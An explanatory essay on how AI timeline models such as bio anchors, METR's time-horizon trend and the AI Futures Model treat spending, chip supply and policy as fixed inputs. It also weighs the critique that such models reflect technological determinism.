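# Treating compute, investment and policy as given in AI timeline models

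## How AI timeline models work and what they take as given

An AI timeline model uses equations and estimates to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The prediction is either a single date or a range of dates with probabilities. Some modellers ask when AI will do all of a company's programming, while others ask when it will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. People who plan for advanced AI use the predictions to judge how much time they have.

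In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Companies or governments could choose to slow down, and a forecast in this form doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so. Spending on AI and the supply of chips also depend on choices, because investors decide how much money to put in and chipmakers decide how many factories to build. Most timeline models represent these choices only as growth rates, which the modeller extrapolates from the recent past.

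### From spending to a date

Most timeline models start from the observation that AI systems trained with more computation tend to perform better. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The usual model then multiplies a series of quantities, starting with an amount of money.

The first step turns dollars into computation. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, a leading AI chip in early 2025 cost about $30,000 and performed around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, so each dollar bought roughly 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per year of running. A company that buys chips by the thousand gets less for its dollar because it also has to pay for power, cooling and fast connections between chips, and because very large orders run into the limits of the semiconductor supply chain, which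 raises the price. Chip supply therefore affects this step by changing how much computation a dollar buys. Multiplying spending by computation per dollar gives training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

The next step accounts for better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. The studies that *GATE* draws on found that the computation needed for a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7x to 2.5x a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the older algorithms.

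What remains is to compare effective compute with the amount that the target ability requires. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, first published in 2023, puts the whole chain into one line:

I × F × A > T

I is the investment in the largest training run in a given year, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from algorithms since the starting year, and T is the effective compute required for the target ability. The ability arrives in the first year in which I × F × A exceeds T.

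All four numbers are uncertain, so the model draws each from a range of plausible values, calculates the year of arrival, and repeats this many times. The probability of arrival by 2030 is the share of runs in which the product has passed T by then. With its default settings, the 2023 model gave a 57% probability of AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution by 2030, and 85% by 2050. A wide range for I reflects the modeller's uncertainty about how fast spending will grow, but it doesn't specify who might decide to spend less, or why.

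### Thresholds and fitted curves

The hardest number to estimate is T, the threshold that effective compute has to cross. Early modellers derived it from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Epoch AI used scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the computation and data used in training, to estimate how much computation a model would need before a human judge could hardly tell its scientific writing from an expert's.

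The alternative is to measure what existing systems can do, fit a curve to the results and extend it. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, does this with the time horizon, a measure of AI ability devised by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take people. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster. To get a date, the modeller guesses which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, fits a curve that relates time horizon to effective compute, and reads off the effective compute at that point, which replaces T.

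Two milestones recur in these forecasts, both defined by what a company would rather give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an automated coder as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than stop using AI for research.

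The fitted curve also has problems. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In November, METR staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Nobody is sure which time horizon an automated coder would need, so the AI Futures Project now also extrapolates company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers.

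Whichever curve the modeller fits, if it gives the amount of effective compute required, the forecast date still depends on how fast effective compute grows, and therefore on spending. A trend line fitted directly against time has no term for spending, but extending it assumes that whatever drove the past trend, including spending, will continue as before.

The chain also simplifies in ways unrelated to policy. *GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of training data and reduces all algorithmic progress to one number. The August 2026 edition of the AI Futures forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledges that treating training compute as a single quantity that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". The modellers keep this approach because it lets them put money, chips and research on one scale.

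### Three ways to treat spending

An exogenous input is a quantity the modeller sets directly instead of calculating it within the model. For example, spending is exogenous if the modeller notes that it has tripled each year and assumes it will keep tripling. That assumption may be well founded, but nothing that happens in the model can change it. Even if AI earned nothing in the model, spending would keep tripling.

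An endogenous variable is a quantity the model calculates from its other parts. In *GATE*, AI that automates work raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research, which leads to more automation. In such a model, investment rises or falls with its return. The modeller still has to supply some inputs, such as how quickly returns diminish, but the model calculates the path of spending.

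A policy lever is an input that represents a decision someone could take. Levers on spending could include a cap on the cost of any one training run from 2028, or a tax on data centres. The modeller runs the model with and without the decision, and the difference between the two forecast dates is its estimated effect. The AI Futures Project took a step towards including such levers in August 2026, when it began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

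A lever is still an exogenous input, since the model does not explain whether anyone will pull it, but unlike a bare growth rate it names a decision. Policy often has no term in the chain, and a modeller who leaves it out in effect assumes that no government will intervene enough to change the other terms. That assumption can shift a forecast by years. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) forecasts transformative AI within 15 years if there is no substantial delay or disaster such as war. Its median is about 20 years after accounting for regulation, other delays and doubts about the model.

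### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the best current system. If spending on the largest training run grows 3x a year, computation per dollar 1.4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, then effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6x a year.

The time to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A gap of 1,000x is three powers of ten, and growth of 12.6x a year is 1.10 powers of ten a year, so the gap closes in about 2.7 years. If spending stays flat and the other growth rates don't change, effective compute grows by 1.4 × 3 = 4.2x a year, or 0.62 powers of ten, and the same gap takes about 4.8 years to close.

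| Years from the start | Effective compute if spending triples yearly (start = 1) | Effective compute if spending stays flat (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 159 | 18 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 74 |
| 4 | 25,200 | 311 |
| 5 | 318,000 | 1,307 |

In this example, spending, which a board of directors or a parliament could change, shifts the date by about two years. The size of the shift depends on the gap to the milestone. If the gap were only tenfold, flat spending would delay the milestone by about eight months; if it were a millionfold, the delay would be more than four years. A forecaster who thinks the milestone is very near can therefore treat spending as given and lose little accuracy, but doing so in a long-range forecast can shift the date by years.

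The first two rates are close to measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth of training costs at 3.5x a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x. Their product is 5.2x, close to the 5x a year at which the training compute of leading language models has grown since 2020.

There is much less agreement about the third term, algorithmic progress. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the rate might be twenty times the one in the example, but only for the narrower question of how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and economic forces, so the figure cannot be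 used as the rate of algorithmic progress.

The example also assumes that algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year when spending stops growing. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips, and a company that freezes its budget may have fewer new chips to run them on. If algorithmic gains dropped to 2x a year as a result, effective compute would grow only 2.8x a year and closing the gap would take 6.7 years. Growth in computation per dollar, set at 1.4x a year, might also slow, because chipmakers fund their research from sales. Changing one exogenous input while holding the others fixed gives the right answer only if the others don't depend on it.

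### The charge against these models

Critics argue that forecasts that represent human decisions as fixed growth rates reflect technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt to it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) applies the term to leading proponents of AI who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on philosophical beliefs about technological change than on facts about the technology.

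By the end, readers should be able to list the decisions a forecaster has treated as given in a timeline forecast and estimate how many years each could shift it. They should also be able to judge how far the criticism of treating these decisions as given still applies when a modeller calculates investment within the model, states the forecast as conditional, writes branching scenarios or adds policy levers.

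## The charge of technological determinism and how much of it holds

Critics who call timeline forecasts deterministic may mean that forecasters believe advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, that their models have no place for human decisions, or that a headline date such as 2027 reads as if nothing could change it. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, someone who campaigns for an international ban on advanced AI could publish a model with no term for a ban, and write beside every date that the model assumes there won't be one.

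Different evidence bears on each claim:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters believe the outcome cannot be otherwise | They say so, or they give the same probability whatever governments do | They attach conditions to their forecasts, or campaign for policies that would change the outcome |
| Their models leave human choices out | Spending and chip supply appear only as growth rates that the modeller took from the past | The model calculates spending, or has an input that stands for a decision |
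| Their headline dates read as if nothing could change them | Readers who see the date think no policy could move it, and news reports drop the conditions | Readers who see the date still expect policy to matter |

Critics often conflate these claims. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how people in AI imagine its future, attributes "a profound determinism" to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Yet the study acknowledges that MIRI thinks governments could prevent this by acting together. MIRI's forecast therefore assumes that they don't, and MIRI publishes it to persuade people to change that. The study also applies the word "determinism" to the investor Marc Andreessen, who explicitly rejects technological determinism, and to the research institute DAIR, which expects AI to deepen inequality unless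 activists force reform. Used this broadly, the term doesn't distinguish people who think choices matter from people who don't.

### Definitions from technology studies

Scholars of technology usually divide technological determinism into two beliefs: that technology develops independently of what society wants, and that it then determines how society changes. Sally Wyatt's *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) also distinguishes four forms of the idea. Justificatory determinism is an excuse, as when managers blame new machines for job cuts they chose to make. Descriptive determinism is what scholars identify in other people's thinking without sharing it. Methodological determinism is the practice of studying the available technology first and turning to society afterwards. Normative determinism is the worry that technical systems have escaped political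 control.

A modeller can extrapolate computing power as a method without believing that the extrapolation has to come true. But an executive who says that his company must build dangerous AI because somebody else will is using determinism to justify building it.

Hardly anyone accepts the label of technological determinist. Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied the subject for his doctorate. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he recalled that his department at Cornell treated determinism as a straw man that nobody seriously defended. Its scholars looked closely at particular inventions and found people arguing and choosing at every step. Dafoe thinks they were right about the details but wrong to dismiss long-run patterns that their methods couldn't explain, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential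 growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

Dafoe's 2015 article sorts the claims called technological determinism, and he described several in the interview. "Technological politics" means that people build political aims into designs, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes hard to change after people have invested money and skill in it, as Americans did with cities built around cars. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that inventions have so many unintended consequences that society drifts where nobody meant to go. Momentum matters most for a timeline model. A company that has paid for a data centre is unlikely to leave it empty, so next year's computing power is easier to predict than that of 2035.

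In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the researcher danah boyd (2024) defines determinism more simply, as the belief that if we do x, then y is inevitable. The alternative, for boyd, is to think in probabilities, where a new technology or law makes some futures more likely and others less likely. Most timeline models already produce probabilities, but not necessarily of this kind. Those in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* model reflect uncertainty about its inputs and don't show how a law would change the odds.

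*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues mainly against the belief that technology determines social change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but only as fast as people and organisations adopted them. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they think institutions can steer the later stages. This is a good objection to forecasts whose milestone is an effect on society. The *Direct Approach* model, for example, goes straight from effective compute to economic effects, which amounts to assuming that people will adopt an ability soon after it exists. The objection has less force against a forecast of the automated coder, which only has to be useful inside one AI company. It also does not help estimate how much a decision to spend less would delay the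 ability itself.

### Who believes that the outcome is fixed

Fisher and Severini write mostly about what people believe. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" for people who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak transformationalists think only that it is likely.

The strong position goes back to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 he argued that we could be more certain that a "singularity" would come than how it would come. A singularity is a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism. In his account, each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new one with a steeper curve takes over, so overall progress stays exponential.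 Fisher and Severini also count Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called the coming future "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft as strong transformationalists.

Their example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named two conditions in 2009: that current trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence is technically possible. Most timeline modellers are weak transformationalists by this standard, because they publish probabilities below 100%.

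Fisher and Severini suspect that confidence in the weak position comes from the strong one. When Bostrom estimated in 2014 how soon human-level AI might come, he relied on surveys of experts who may already have absorbed the singularity idea. In one of the surveys, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. This criticism of the surveys is fair, but it has less force against a compute model, because anyone can inspect and change the model's inputs. However, Bostrom's condition that current trends continue is also the central assumption of compute models, and the spending trend consists of decisions by boards and investors.

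The paper also asks what trajectory each camp assumes for technology, and describes three possible worlds. In a world of stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations can clear them. In a steady state the two keep pace, and in a singularity innovations outpace bottlenecks and make further innovation easier. As evidence for the gloomier worlds, Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A timeline modeller has to take a position on which trajectory is right when choosing the rate of algorithmic progress. Still, the three worlds differ in how hard innovation is, and a society could choose to slow down in any of them. Much of the disagreement that Fisher and Severini describe is therefore about technical and economic difficulty rather than human choice.

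Skeptics of AI progress also leave choices out. The physicist Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72%. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90%. Modis and Kurzweil disagreed about the shape of the curve, but neither included a term for what companies or governments might decide.

Fisher and Severini's strongest point about choice is that if AI that matches people across most tasks does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini add that the advantage motivates only people who believe such machines are coming.

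If Fisher and Severini are right, a published forecast can change the spending that the forecaster took as given. An early date attracts investors, their money buys chips, and the date moves closer. A model that extrapolates past spending includes whatever effect such beliefs had on it, but can't show what would happen if investors stopped believing. An alarming forecast could also delay the date by persuading a government to intervene. They argue from incentives and don't measure either effect.

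Some forecasters do hold the strong view. Fortune reported that the Epoch AI researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were joining Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In their essay for the company, discussed below, they say the future of AI is already written. Yet all three also co-wrote *GATE*, which explains more of the spending than most rival models do because its investment responds to returns. A forecaster's belief in inevitability is therefore a poor guide to what their model leaves out.

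### The argument that incentives fix the course

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions, which limits the order in which they can come. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the next invention, and often several people do at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

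The authors then ask why some technologies seem to be under control. Many countries restrict nuclear power, which they can replace with coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The authors conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives whoever adopts it a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI that could do any job would be such a technology, because a country that refused it would fall far behind others.

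Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI start-up, objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody could prove this wrong. If people develop a technology, a determinist can say its advantage was decisive, and if they don't, that it wasn't decisive enough or that they haven't had enough time. Drago also gives counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. In AI, Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, which today's language models are based on, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago believes decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. He doesn't show that it was decades, and a determinist would reply that somebody else would soon have done the same.

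For a timeline model, though, "soon" matters most. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that people can forgo it. Their thesis would hold whether AI automated all work in 2030 or in 2070, but a forecaster who had predicted 2030 would be 40 years off if it happened in 2070. Their only evidence about timing in AI is that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They infer the 2020 date from chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, which depended on how many chips its customers had chosen to buy.

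Dafoe better explains how free choices can add up to a constrained path. Critics of determinism say that technology only opens a door and that people decide whether to walk through. The historian Alex Roland favours this metaphor, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology as long as it has the resources to live as it likes. But if another group adopts the technology and becomes richer or stronger, the first has to follow or lose resources to it, even if nobody intends this result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises Dafoe's 2015 article as saying that everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but competition constrains what happens at large scale.

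His main example is Japan. Dafoe says the government under the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had largely lost the skill. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon and demanded trade, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt itself as an industrial and military power. The case supports Dafoe's mechanism because an outside rival ended Japan's policy, but it also supports his critics because the policy had lasted about 200 years.

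### When competition justifies a fixed input

Competition makes it reasonable to treat spending as given when only one company among several is deciding what to spend. Suppose the leading company is due to reach some milestone in January 2029 and its closest rival is six months behind. If the leader stops and the rival carries on at the same pace, the milestone arrives in July 2029, a delay equal to the leader's head start. The delay could be shorter if the leader's staff, customers and chips go to the rival, or longer if the rival was spending so much only to keep up. A forecaster who leaves out a single company's choices therefore risks an error of months.

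The same reasoning gives a different answer for a government. A government can bind every company in its territory, so the relevant lead is the country's lead over the next country. If several countries with the leading companies and the main chip factories acted together, the delay would last until an outsider caught up or a member broke the agreement. Competition would still put pressure on the agreement, but how long it held would depend on how well the members could check on one another. A fixed growth rate leaves all of this out, so it is a good enough approximation for a company planning around its rivals but a poor one for a government deciding whether to join such an agreement.

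Whether an input can be treated as fixed also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the next year or so, a fixed input is reasonable, more because companies have already signed contracts and started buildings than because of competition. Over half a century, Dafoe's mechanism gives some reason to expect that somebody will build any technology with a large military or economic advantage, though a forecast that long is more about whether the technology is built than when. Competition supports a fixed input least in forecasts of roughly three to fifteen years, because governments have time to change course but rivals may not have time to undo the change.

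Dafoe also argues that breakthroughs have time windows in which they are likely to happen. The basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before computation was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so a long delay became unlikely. This is a good reason to tie algorithmic progress to the price of computation, but a weaker reason to treat growth in spending on the largest training runs as given, because no student can pay for those runs.

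Even fierce competition doesn't determine how fast spending grows. Companies in a race will spend as much as they can raise, which depends on investors' confidence, interest rates and earnings from AI. Spending might double or quadruple each year under that pressure. The pressure can also change. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined in the modern era, although fear of losing ground to a rival country still motivates governments.

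### Leaving a choice out as a simplification

A modeller can leave a decision out of a model and still believe that someone could take it. Political decisions are good candidates for omission because there is so little data for estimating them. A modeller who guessed at them would mix a fairly well-measured quantity with a badly measured one, and readers couldn't tell which had moved the date. A forecast without new policy also provides the baseline needed to estimate how many years a policy would add.

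This reply refutes the claim that forecasters believe AI's course is inevitable, except for those who say so outright. The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which would be pointless if its members thought a slowdown impossible. Dafoe goes further and argues that determinists can help people who want to change the future. He says activists who understand which efforts the system will resist can put their energy into changes that will last.

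But even if that reply is right, the models leave choices out, which is harmless only if including them would change the forecast little. The invented example in the previous section illustrates that, for spending, this is true only when the milestone is near. Leaving choices out may also push dates in one direction. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, for example, moved later once it allowed for regulation, other delays and doubts about the model. But governments can also speed AI up, with subsidies or a state programme, so a modeller can't assume that adding policy always makes the date later.

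Critics have offered the least evidence for their claim that headline dates read as if nothing could change them. Fisher and Severini describe how António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited a statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction in June 2023, within two weeks of its release. He called it the warning of "scientists and experts" and didn't mention how deeply experts disagreed. This shows how quickly uncertainty can be lost when a claim reaches a policymaker, but it doesn't show how people read dates, because the statement contained none. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* suggests that audiences find comfort in a future somebody has already scripted, which would give them a reason to overlook a forecast's conditions. Researchers could easily test the claim directly by showing some people only a forecast date, showing others the date with its condition,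 and asking both groups how long a new law could delay the predicted event.

Modellers can defend an omission as only a simplification if readers know what was left out. A sentence about deliberate slowdowns alerts readers to one kind of decision, but not to investors losing patience, chipmakers deciding against another factory, or officials restricting exports. Any of these could change the date without anyone intending to slow AI down.

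## Finding the inputs a forecast takes as given

Forecasters rarely list in one place all the numbers they chose on other people's behalf. A reader can usually recover them from the model's description or its spreadsheet in five steps:

1. List every quantity the modeller feeds in, including growth rates, ceilings and the threshold for the target ability.
2. Ask who decides each one. Nobody decides how fast a human brain computes, but boards and investors decide what to spend, and governments decide which chips a company may export.
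3. Work out what form each input takes: a fixed path, a probability distribution, an outcome that the model calculates, or a policy lever.
4. Search the text for what the forecaster writes about regulation and deliberate delay.
5. Check whether the headline date carries the same caveats.

Decisions can be hidden in a forecast's thresholds as well as in its growth rates, which are the obvious place to look. Some decisions don't appear in the list of inputs because the modeller fitted a curve to their combined result.

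### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that forecast transformative AI by comparing computers with biology. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Tom Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* later borrowed her way of estimating the threshold for it. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra said she used the date when the necessary computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. That date depends partly on how much somebody decides to pay.

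The threshold is the computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra made six estimates of it, which she called anchors. The lowest starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and comes to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP after adjustments. The highest, about 10<sup>41</sup>, counts the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved. Three others assume a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, and differ in how long the network has to act before it learns whether it succeeded. Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to the one that assumes feedback after anything from a quarter of an hour to several days, which puts the threshold at about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

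Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing speed was the most important number in the model. Nobody can change it, but people influence all the inputs on the other side of the calculation. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her assumptions that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

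Cotra based the ceiling of 1% of American output on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which governments paid for, so it depends on a political judgement about how much a country would devote to a single goal. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion reaches the ceiling in about 2042, and after that it can grow only as fast as the economy. If Cotra had used 1% of world output, which is about four times larger, spending would have reached the ceiling about four years later.

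The threshold also depends on a judgement about investors. Cotra gave less weight to very low estimates because if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would probably have trained one already. Filan suggested that developers might hold back if they thought the project could cause a catastrophe, and Cotra replied that she didn't expect them to be so altruistic. She may be right, but her reply is a prediction about what companies will choose, and a reader who checked only the growth rates would miss it.

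The model has no term for regulation. Cotra thought it gave too much probability to early dates, partly because of possible unforeseen bottlenecks, and she names regulation as an example. The calculation gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median. People who repeat the date tend to omit her caveat and the distinction between computation being affordable and AI arriving. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, describes the headline result simply as "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s".

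### METR's trend line

METR's extrapolation of time horizons has far fewer inputs. It assumes that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/D</sup>

H<sub>0</sub> is the time horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. Calendar time is the only input that changes. As the AI Futures Project points out, the formula can't account for changes in how fast compute or the research workforce grows, or for AI that speeds up research.

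D reflects the combined effect of everything that companies, investors and governments did during the years used to fit the line. The invented example from the first section suggests how much spending might contribute: effective compute grew 12.6x a year when spending tripled every year, and 4.2x a year when spending stayed flat. Suppose the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute and doubles every four months while spending triples every year. Flat spending would then lengthen the doubling time to about seven months, even if algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

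Choosing which years to fit a trend to involves an assumption about how companies will behave. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks a likely reason is that companies began to use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He doubts that they can keep increasing its share at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. When he put a plain exponential trend into his group's model, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, it was 2030. The earlier date therefore depends partly on whether companies can repeat the increase they made in 2024 and 2025.

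### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model separates some of the inputs that METR's line combines. It has one input series for the leading AI company's compute and another for its human workforce. The company uses compute to train models and run experiments, while its staff write code and choose which experiments to run. Human labour and compute are exogenous, but AI labour is endogenous because the model calculates how much of the staff's work AI takes over.

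The forecasters projected both series themselves. They expect growth to slow eventually as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. They say that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The forecasters had assumed faster growth in compute and labour in the model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025. That model predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model, with Eli Lifland's median values, predicted it in December 2031. The forecasters attribute about one of the five extra years to slower growth in compute and labour, another to adding experiment compute to the model, and about one more to revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon trend. The largest change, about two years, came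 from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

The one-year figure covers compute and labour together, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from each. It also doesn't show who would cause the slowdown. If a government refused visas to foreign engineers, for example, the model would show only slower growth in the labour series. To find the effect of the visa rule, a reader would have to estimate separately how many researchers it would keep away.

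The first revision of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), kept these decisions but moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters now estimated that time horizons were doubling faster, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. They listed no change in the compute or labour series among their reasons. New measurements of AI's abilities moved the dates more than the slower series had in December.

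Lifland's main manual corrections didn't involve policy either. In December 2025 he set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. By November 2026 the headline had improved to include the condition about deliberate slowdowns.

| Input | Who decides | Biological anchors (2020) | METR's trend line | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
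|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Companies, investors, governments | Fixed path: $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP | No term; contained in the slope | No separate term; part of the compute series |
| Chips | Chipmakers, export officials | Fixed path: price of computation halves every 2.5 years, then levels off | No term; contained in the slope | Part of the compute series, which the forecasters set |
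| Labour | Companies, immigration officials | No term; algorithms improve along a fixed path | No term; contained in the slope | Human workforce set by the forecasters; AI labour calculated by the model |
| Policy | Governments | No term; a caveat about regulation in the text | No term; the effects of past policy are in the slope | No term; the headline gained a condition in 2026 |

### How the assumed paths compared with events

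Cotra's forecast, the oldest of the three, is the easiest to check. Its spending path was roughly right up to 2025, and Astral Codex Ten judges that she came close on both spending and the price of computation. Her starting values for 2025 were $1 billion and 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, which imply a training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

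Other forecasters did much worse on spending. In 2022, 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, took part in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Rose Hadshar, who compared their answers with Cotra's for the institute, found that Epoch AI's estimates had already overtaken some of them by 2023. Extending a trend in spending worked better in this case than expecting companies to be cautious. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2070, compared with 46% by 2050 with her own.

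According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow benchmark. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

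Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at 3.6x a year and the actual growth at 10.7x. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5x a year. Growing from 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> of her most heavily weighted anchor takes about 20 years at 2.5x a year and less than eight at 10.7x. This calculation is crude because it ignores the ceiling on spending, but it shows how a forecast with a sensible threshold could still be more than a decade out. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

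*Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, found a similar gap between the assumed growth of about 2.5x a year and the measured 12x. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Both retrospectives use Epoch AI's measurements, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Cotra's path for spending, the input most plainly up to boards and investors, was one of her better ones, so it would be wrong to blame her error on technological determinism. Treating each input as a separate path may still have contributed. Companies that raise more money can hire more researchers and run more experiments, but in her model a boom in spending had no effect on algorithms. The spending path was also tested only in a period when no government capped the size of training runs, so the result doesn't show how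 a fixed path would perform under a cap.

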